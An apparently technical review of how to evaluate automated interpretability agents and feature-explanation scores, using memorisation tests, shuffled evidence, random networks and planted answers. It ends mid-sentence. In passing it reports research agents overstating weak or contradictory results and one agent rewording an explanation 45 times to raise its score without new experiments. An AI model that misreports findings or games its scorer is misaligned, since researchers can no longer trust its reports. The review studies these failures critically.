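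The clearest evidence on limits comes from Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same targets as DAFI and up to ten rounds. With no token limit, it met every target for 19 of 25 features. When it could not start another round after using as many tokens as DAFI had, it succeeded on only 2. The restricted agent always finished its first round and averaged 3.1 million tokens per feature, four times what DAFI used, so the first round probably exhausted the budget in many cases. The restricted result therefore shows little about how well Claude Code can explain features when it can revise its explanations.

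### Limits on experiments

Some pipelines limit the number of experiments an agent runs instead of the number of rounds. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that explains a model's behavior rather than its internal features. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, in each of which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs in new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

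More experiments let the agent rule out more alternative causes. This matters because Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They therefore treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. They don't compare smaller and larger budgets in their main results, so the benefit of going from 5 experiments to 15 is unknown.

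Running more experiments also makes a fluke more likely, especially with few responses per experiment. Suppose a behavior occurs half the time and none of the edits affects it. With ten responses before an edit and ten after, the measured rate has a 4% chance of changing by at least 50 percentage points. If all the experiments share the same ten original responses, the chance of at least one such result is 15% with 5 experiments and 31% with 15. With 30 responses before and 30 after each edit, the chance is below 1% even with 15 experiments.

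Karvonen and colleagues use 30 responses for evaluation data, but only ten responses and fewer experiments for training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses ten responses per edit, and keeps an investigation only if a separate language model call scores it at least 8 out of 10. This filter can remove results that make no sense, but it may keep plausible ones that arose by chance.

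Negative results also need to be checked against the iteration limit, since an agent may fail only because it had too few attempts. Karvonen and colleagues gave agents up to five calls to tools that read a model's activations, but the tools did not help the agents predict the effects of prompt edits. The result held when the researchers varied the number of calls, so the limit of five is unlikely to explain it.

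### Runs that do not finish

An agent can also fail to produce any explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA, the agent for vision models, with GPT-4o on 100 neurons from each of two models. The first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other, so the researchers reran MAIA on those neurons. The final set of descriptions looks complete despite these initial failures.

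The researchers also tried three smaller open models, which couldn't run MAIA properly. Their problems included writing code that didn't run, losing track of images in long prompts and accepting only one image at a time. But *LINE* (2026) reports excellent neuron labels from a loop that needs only Llama 3.1 8B and an image generator. Small models may therefore be able to revise explanations even if they can't handle MAIA's tools. A fair comparison of language models should separate runs that crashed from runs that ended with a poor explanation.

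A run that hits the iteration limit is incomplete because the agent has an explanation but might have rejected it in the next round. Leaving these runs out would make the agent look better, because they tend to involve the hardest features. It is more informative to keep them and report how many runs met their targets, gave up, hit the limit or produced nothing.

Reporting scores by round shows whether more rounds would have helped, but the average has to cover the same features throughout. In this invented example, the agent stops after one round on feature A and continues with feature B:

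| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Feature B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average of features still running | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average with A's last score carried forward | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Averaging only the features still running makes it look as if the second round lowered scores and the third only restored them. Carrying A's score forward shows the steady improvement.

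With scores for every round, a reader can also see, without rerunning the agent, what a lower limit would have produced. The scores should come from passages the agent never sees, and the agent must not know its limit. An agent that knows it has ten rounds might plan its experiments differently from one that knows it has five, so testing the lower limit would then take a separate run.

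## Repeating agent runs and testing whether the agent uses its evidence

An agent can give the same explanation in every run because its experiments consistently support it, or because its language model would give that explanation without them. Repeating the run can't distinguish these cases, and a handful of repeats is too few to show that the answer is stable. To test whether an agent uses its evidence, researchers have to change the evidence and check whether the explanation changes.

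### Why runs diverge

An early difference between two agent runs can change all their later evidence. Haklay and colleagues published one run in which an agent studied head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. The agent tried sentences about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head copies the recipient's name only when the recipient is human. A run that tried only sentences about people would have had no reason to add that condition.

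The best measurements of variation between repeated runs come from coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 bug-fixing tasks, repeating each task ten times with the same settings. Two runs typically began to differ within the first 1% of their text. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) only delayed this. For one model, it moved the median first difference from token 5 at the usual temperature to token 56.

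A different token can change whether a run succeeds, though it may only change how the same plan is worded. In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, and then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to look through the source more generally in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

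As with feature scores, a steady average can hide differences between individual runs. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points between runs. But it solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, and 52.9% in at least one. An interpretability agent could likewise explain half of a circuit's heads correctly in every run, but a different half each time.

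Comparing two agents' average scores also takes more runs than most papers report. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points, each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference.

### How many repeats are needed

Suppose an agent gives a certain explanation with probability p, its agreement rate. The chance that n independent runs all give it is pⁿ. If all n runs do agree, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which pⁿ is below 0.05:

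p < 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the same explanation | Agreement rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | Below 37% |
| 5 | Below 55% |
| 10 | Below 74% |
| 20 | Below 86% |
| 59 | Below 95% |

Three identical answers are weak evidence that the agent is consistent, because an explanation it gives only 40% of the time still has a 6% chance of coming up three times in a row.

The table applies only if the tester chose the explanation before the runs, for example from a published paper. If the explanation comes from the first run, only the later runs test it, so three identical answers rule out only rates below 22%. Disagreement is more informative, because one different answer proves that the rate is below 100%. If nine of ten runs agree, the tester can rule out only rates below 61%.

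Fifty-nine runs per feature is rarely practical. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an agent for SAE features, report costs of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so 59 runs on one feature would cost about $23 to $100. Estimating the average agreement rate for a whole pipeline is cheaper. Running the agent twice on each of 100 features estimates that rate to within about 10 percentage points, but doesn't show which explanations are stable.

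### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce what human researchers had written about six circuits. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components and had to work out what each component did. It could see where a head attends and which next tokens the head's output favours, and could use activation patching. Claude then grouped the components by function.

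GPT-5 judged each of the agent's explanations by choosing which of the human descriptions for the same circuit it matched. The last column of the table gives the accuracy an agent would have if it described every component as a member of the largest group, calculated from the published groups.

| Task | Model | Components | Human groups | Accuracy from one repeated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
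| Mary and John (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Mary and John (IOI) | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Contents of boxes (entity tracking) | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

High accuracy means much less on some of these tasks than on others. In Greater-Than, one group contains only attention heads and the other only MLPs, so the judge might pick the right group just because an explanation mentions attention.

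The agent did about as well as a one-shot system, which gave Claude results from the same tools on ten prompts. Neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent's extra experiments may still have been useful, because the judge only chose between groups and gave no credit for further detail. For example, finding that head 9.9 ignores companies would not raise the agent's score if "copies the recipient's name" already matched the right description.

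The human descriptions can also be wrong. In the box task, researchers had labeled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 prompts. For 28 of the 40, the correct object received the most attention on fewer than half of the prompts, and for one head it did so on 2%. An agent that accurately reported this behavior could lose marks for contradicting the human label.

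Results varied substantially from run to run. Haklay and colleagues ran the agent's analysis three times per task and grouped the components five times after each analysis, then averaged over the 15 groupings. The five groupings from one analysis share the same explanations, so averaging them reduces only the noise from grouping, and each task has only three repeats of the explanations.

### When runs agree from memory

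The Mary-and-John circuit is one of the best known in the field, and Claude had memorised it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without providing any experimental results or web access, Claude listed the heads by number. The published answer has 16 of the 18 heads in the right group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

The agent's prompt gives the head's layer and number along with example sentences, which is enough for it to recall the answer from memory. Three runs could therefore agree on what head 9.9 does even if the experiments contributed nothing, in which case the agreement would measure how reliably Claude recalls a paper.

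Memorisation is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and it rarely used the original paper's terms. One exception was a one-shot explanation that called head 9.9 a "name mover", the published name for its group. Neither system reproduced the human analysis perfectly, but that doesn't rule out memorisation either.

An agent that hasn't memorised a circuit can still guess its algorithm. Claude said it didn't know the circuit for the box task, but from one example sentence it proposed an algorithm much like the published one. Runs that start from the same good guess will tend to agree.

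An agent can also reach the published conclusion when its own results contradict it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an agent replicate the Mary-and-John study. The agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suggest memorisation as a possible cause. Another possible cause is general over-optimism, since they found that research agents often report positive results on weak evidence.

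They check replications by having the same language model repeat the work from the plan and code in a fresh session, without the original report. A separate agent then compares the conclusions. On another task, the repeat run found a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, because the first agent had evaluated only 20 examples without explaining why. Withholding the report stops the second agent from copying it, but both sessions could still repeat a conclusion the model memorised in training.

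### Mixing permuted results into the evidence

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned. For each result, they shuffled the numbers, for example by assigning a head's attention weights to random tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Both systems ran on the Mary-and-John task at seven values of α, with three random seeds each. Accuracy fell clearly only above α = 0.7.

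The fall at high α shows that Claude used the results, since shuffling them would have made no difference if it had relied on memory alone. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't fully explain the systems' performance.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled in the answer from memory while the results were getting worse, or the results may still have contained enough information. To see how much information can survive, suppose a head gives 0.86 of its attention to the recipient's name and 0.01 to each of 14 other tokens. At α = 0.7, the recipient's name gets 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.27, while one random token gets about 0.61.

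On a single prompt, the result now points to the wrong token. But if the program shuffles each prompt separately, the wrong token changes from prompt to prompt, while the recipient's name stays at 0.27. The agent starts with results from ten prompts, so it could still find the pattern. Even at α = 0.9, the name would get almost ten times as much attention as an ordinary token. A stable score up to 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

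The most useful setting is α = 1, where the tool results carry no information about the head. Any accuracy above that of guessing must then come from memory or from clues in the prompt, such as the layer number. The earlier table shows that guessing could reach at least 22%.

Even a complete collapse at α = 1 wouldn't rule out that Claude relies on a memorised answer when the results look plausible and drops it when they look like nonsense. Shuffling can't test this because it removes the real pattern without replacing it with a different one.

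### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

A stronger test gives the agent clear evidence for a different answer. Zhang and Li did this with agents that analyse biological data in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026). For each of 18 multiple-choice questions, they prepared versions of the data in which the evidence was unchanged, missing or reversed. For example, for a question about which gene identifies a type of cell, they could delete that gene or swap its values with another gene's. They then used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

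Agents built on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data. They scored 41% on Zhang and Li's stricter measure, which counts a correct answer only if the agent changes or qualifies it when the evidence is missing and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Multiple-choice questions allow this kind of elimination, so the gap might be smaller for an agent that writes its own explanations.

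Zhang and Li also prove that no score based on a single run with the original data can show whether an answer depends on the evidence, because two agents could behave identically on that data and differently on an edited version. The same argument applies to any number of repeats, since an agent that gives the same answer in a hundred runs on the original evidence might also give it without that evidence.

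On ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. This suggests that seeing the names had led the agents to use what they already knew.

Reversing the evidence and hiding component names would both work for circuits. The tools could reverse the evidence by returning head 10.7's results when the agent asks about head 9.9, and vice versa. Both heads attend to names, but 9.9 makes the name it attends to more likely as the next word and 10.7 makes it less likely. An agent that follows the results would say that "head 9.9" suppresses names, while one that relies on memory would say that it copies them. The prompt could hide which heads are being tested by replacing their layer and head numbers with arbitrary labels.

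Agents sometimes accept evidence that contradicts a familiar answer. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude agent data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. The agent recovered an altered law of gravity in four of five trials, but an altered law of air resistance in only one of five. In one of the failures, its fit favoured the altered law, but it chose the textbook version for simplicity. Only 22 of the 60 planned trials have been graded. The textbook law also predicted the new data well enough to pass the test, so the agent had little reason to reject it.

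### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs neither human descriptions nor a judge. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions.

They make two exchanges for each pair of heads. The first swaps the weights that decide which tokens a head attends to (KQ), and the second swaps the weights that decide what it passes on (OV). After each swap, they compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is:

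distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

They average this over 40 example prompts. The silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits the distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the silhouette score is 0.5. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the score is −0.5, and the head would fit better in the other group. The table gives the average score over all heads. The last column gives Kendall's τ, which measures whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agree more with the human groups. τ runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

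| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent: mean (best) | One-shot: mean (best) | Kendall's τ (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.739 (under 0.01) |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.034 (0.81) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.506 (0.02) |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.318 (0.02) |
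| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.378 (under 0.01) |

Both systems beat random groups on every task, but their average scores were near or below zero. Scores also varied a lot between runs. On the acronym task, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 around a mean of −0.02, and its best grouping scored 0.30, well above the human grouping.

The measure tracks the human groups on four of the five tasks. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.739 means the two measures put about 87% of pairs of groupings in the same order, and a τ of 0.318 means about 66%. The p-values are probably too small, because groupings based on the same analysis aren't independent.

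For Pythia-160M, τ is 0.034, so the two measures order only about 52% of pairs the same way, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The human groups may be part of the reason, since one of them consists only of the "previous-token head" that often attends more to other tokens. The measure may also contribute, because four of the seven human groups contain a single head. The usual convention gives such a head a silhouette score of zero, since its group has no other head to compare it with.

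Swapping heads has other weaknesses. If two heads barely affect the output, swapping them changes little, so they will look alike even if they do different things. Heads in distant layers may do the same thing but look different, because each has learned to work with the signals at its own layer.

The measure still lets researchers choose between runs without human labels. But it scores only the grouping, so a correct group of heads with a wrong description gets a perfect score. Groups that Claude remembered from a paper would also score well, so the measure can't replace tests that change the evidence.

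### When human experts score worse

If memorised circuits are a poor test, SAE features are an obvious alternative, because few of them have well-known explanations. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of explaining 27 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features, and their own agent, which could test sentences, change a feature's strength and score its draft explanations. For the third method, interpretability researchers ran similar experiments on Neuronpedia and then wrote explanations by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the explanations.

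| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary lists scores of 84% for Delphi, 82% for the agent and 58% for the experts. The first two are averages of three tests, but the experts' score is for detection alone. The experts averaged 68% across the same three tests.

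The experts still did much worse. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations are more accurate because they also cover weak activations, but that the scorer has trouble applying the details. For another feature, the expert's explanation scored 30.5%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so either the scorer tended to apply the explanation backwards or the explanation was wrong.

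A detection score therefore measures how well a particular language model can use a description to sort a particular set of passages. The score is related to the description's accuracy, but a short description of the most common case can score higher than a fuller one. The score also depends on what the experts set out to write. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, human descriptions scored about the same as those from language models.

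The agent also had an advantage over the experts because it could check its drafts against the scorer. In one run, it rephrased an explanation 45 times without running any new experiments, and gained 2 percentage points. It rarely used its tool for changing a feature's strength to test how the feature affects the model's output, because those findings don't raise the score. It also lost earlier findings in long runs, so even useful experiments didn't always influence the final explanation.

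A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest possible score. Human experts scored far below both. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low human scores as weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that many features may have no neat explanation, but scores so far below those of the automated methods don't show where a ceiling is.

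The 2-point gap between Delphi and the agent could easily be chance, since there were only 27 features and each method won 13. The experts' result is harder to attribute to luck, because three equally good methods would win about nine features each. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged 19 of Delphi's first 50 explanations inadequate (38%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 52%), though that percentage depends on their own criteria for a good explanation.

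## Ruling out results that are stable but wrong

A pipeline can give the same result every time and still be wrong. Suppose an explainer labels every feature "common words". The descriptions will match perfectly across reruns. The scores may also repeat, giving a high ICC, because the few features that do respond to words like "the" will score well in every draw and the rest will score badly. To expose the problem, researchers have to run the pipeline on a case where they already know what should happen, such as a network that has learned nothing.

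Formal guarantees based on repetition have the same weakness. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes running a labeling method on many bootstrap datasets and reporting a set of likely concepts instead of one. For example, if 100 runs return "dog" 60 times, "pet" 30 times and "animal" 10 times, the set might be "dog" and "pet". A theorem bounds the probability that the set contains the right concept. But the theorem assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that the method's similarity measure can distinguish it from the others. If the only candidate is "common words" and that label is wrong, all 100 runs will still return it, and the guarantee won't apply.

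### Spoiling a correct description

As a control on the score itself, a researcher can make a correct description worse and check whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron.

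| Description | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", and precision gives it the same score as "dog". Only the Jaccard index scores the correct description, "pet", above all the others.

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two tests. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate a description that is too broad. To pass each test, a score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. Of 18 scores tested on vision and language models, five passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the Jaccard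 index and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The AUC, which many pipelines use for detection, failed because it fell for only 59% of real neurons when the researchers added extra labels. It often doesn't fall because most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and a description fits exactly those 10. If the description is broadened to fit 10 others as well, the Jaccard index drops from 1 to 0.5, but the AUC drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because the description still correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive passages.

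Pearson correlation passed the test when the inputs were a random sample, but not when half of them were the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, as in Bills and colleagues' simulation method. With that sampling, extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of neurons. The over-broad description of the "stop" feature could score well for the same reason.

These tests also apply to the scores in *FADE*. Purity is closest to a score that had borderline results. Clarity relies on passages that a language model writes from the description, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores of this kind favour narrow descriptions. If a neuron responds to all cats and the description is "black cats", every generated passage will activate it, and none will show that the neuron also responds to other cats.

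A score can pass both tests and still be poor, so the researchers also tested the scores on neurons with known meanings. In the last layer of an image classifier, for example, each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. Pearson correlation scored 0.88, AUC 0.77 and recall 0.67. Correlation with half of the inputs taken from the strongest activations scored only 0.66.

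Even the label "common words" would have nearly perfect recall, since it fits nearly every passage. Its AUC would be close to 0.5, which would reveal the problem, but making a description twice as broad as it should be would barely lower the AUC.

### Random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so its features should score much lower if the score measures what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with SAEs for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each SAE. These were the networks:

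| Network | What changes |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights have their values from before training |
| Fully randomised | Random numbers replace all weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output stay as trained |
| Noise input | The weights stay as trained, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears |

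For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, and only the noise-input control scored near chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored relatively low, and earlier researchers had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. Trained and random networks therefore don't always score similarly, but they do in the larger models, which are closer to the ones people want to explain.

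The obvious reply is that a random network still passes on structure from its input text. Each token enters with the same vector every time, so the network's activations still depend on which token it was. Heap and colleagues show this with a simple model. Let z be a list of underlying features, most of them zero, and let the matrix D mix them into an activation x:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by random weights W gives:

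Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The features now have different directions, the columns of WD instead of D, but z is the same, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and toy experiments suggest that these preserve the structure or even sharpen it.

The published examples fit this explanation. In the step-0 network, one feature is active on "papers", and its description is roughly "the word 'papers'". That description is correct, but its high score isn't evidence that the network had learned something about papers. The noise-input control also shows that the scores aren't meaningless, since they fall when there is no pattern to describe.

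To separate learned features from inherited ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random networks it tended to stay low. High entropy alone isn't enough to identify learned features, because the noise-input control also had high entropy throughout. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high scores. Comparing trained and random networks on high-entropy features alone could therefore help show that a pipeline has found learned features.

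### What to compare a result with

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and demonstrates it on a version of the language model BERT with random weights.

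The demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews. It checks whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with whether the review is positive or negative. Several do, with p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about ten such results in 200 tests. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove them.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicts the sentiment better than guessing. Here a correction may not help, because the effect can be real. A word like "awful" affects a random network's activations in a way that the probe can learn to use. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on random networks instead of with 50%. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries about probes and makes many of the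 remaining effects much smaller.

One random network isn't enough for a significance test. If a researcher runs the pipeline on R random networks, and b of them score at least as high as the trained one, the usual p-value is:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + R)

With only one random network for comparison, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds to estimate uncertainty, but only for their smallest model.

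Researchers can also randomise a single block, rather than the whole network, to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or use a checkpoint from early in training to test whether the result appeared only later. The right control depends on the claim. If a paper claims that layer 10 computes sentiment, beating a fully random network is weak support, because the information might already be in the trained embeddings. A network with trained embeddings and random layers would be a stricter control.

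### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways. The frozen decoder keeps each feature's direction at its random starting value. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and trains only the activation threshold and the decoder.

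If the usual tests measure what an SAE has learned, a normal SAE should do far better than all three. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

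Variance explained measures reconstruction quality, and a perfect copy scores 1. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to detect a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers copy feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

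Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random controls match fully trained SAEs. Their summary compares the trained SAE with the best control on each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but no single control matches it on every test. Even with only three seeds, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

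The editing scores are also harder to compare than they look, because an edit that does nothing still scores 0.5 overall (0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone). Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder has only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage. In layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The controls match the fully trained SAEs there because the edits barely work for any of them.

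The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful control, but it isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r is 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can make u any direction perpendicular to r. The direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature of the model, while a random direction would typically have about 0.02. However, raising the minimum similarity to r from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the coefficient of u from 0.6 to 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681. Small adjustments to random directions therefore seem to be enough for much of the editing result.

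Explanation scores need a different control, one with a frozen encoder, because they depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder learn their encoders normally, so it is unsurprising that descriptions of the soft-frozen SAE's features scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the explanation score does distinguish a trained SAE from one with a random encoder. These scores come from a single run with 200 features per SAE.

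### Planted answers

Random controls show what a pipeline reports when there is little or nothing to find. Planting a known answer shows whether it can find something that is there. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right number of active ones, then measured how well it recovered each true direction f:

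recovery(f) = the highest cosine similarity between f and any of the SAE's directions

When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types reconstructed the data reasonably well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

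The difficulty of the planted problem strongly affects recovery. Heap and colleagues planted 512 directions in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension instead of 32, with about five active at a time. Their SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Nobody knows which setup is closer to a real language model. TopK's success also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other SAE types.

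*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits. ACDC identified the true edges much better than subnetwork probing, an older method, and about as well as EAP-IG. These circuits are simpler than those in a large language model, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on real ones, but success on them doesn't guarantee that it will. A language model may also have memorised descriptions of famous circuits, a problem that planted circuits avoid.

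### Retrained dictionaries

Another control keeps the network and the data the same but retrains the SAE from a different random seed. If SAEs find the model's own features, both runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

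SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Longer training raised this overlap, and adding more features lowered it. On GPT-2, standard ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Shared seeds can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly come from their starting values.

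A feature that doesn't reappear in another SAE may still describe the model correctly. One SAE might have separate features for dogs and cats where another has a single feature for pets, and all three descriptions could be accurate. One of the unshared features on Pythia-160M was active on definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description had a detection score of 0.91. Its closest match in the other SAE was a punctuation feature that scored 0.46. Features found in more SAEs had higher scores on average, but discarding the rest would also discard some good explanations.

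Seed dependence is a bigger problem for claims about the whole list of features. If a researcher finds no feature for deception in one SAE, that SAE may have happened not to learn one. Counting a model's features on some topic has the same problem.

Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore removed a feature from a model, separately removed its partner from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes, the error is:

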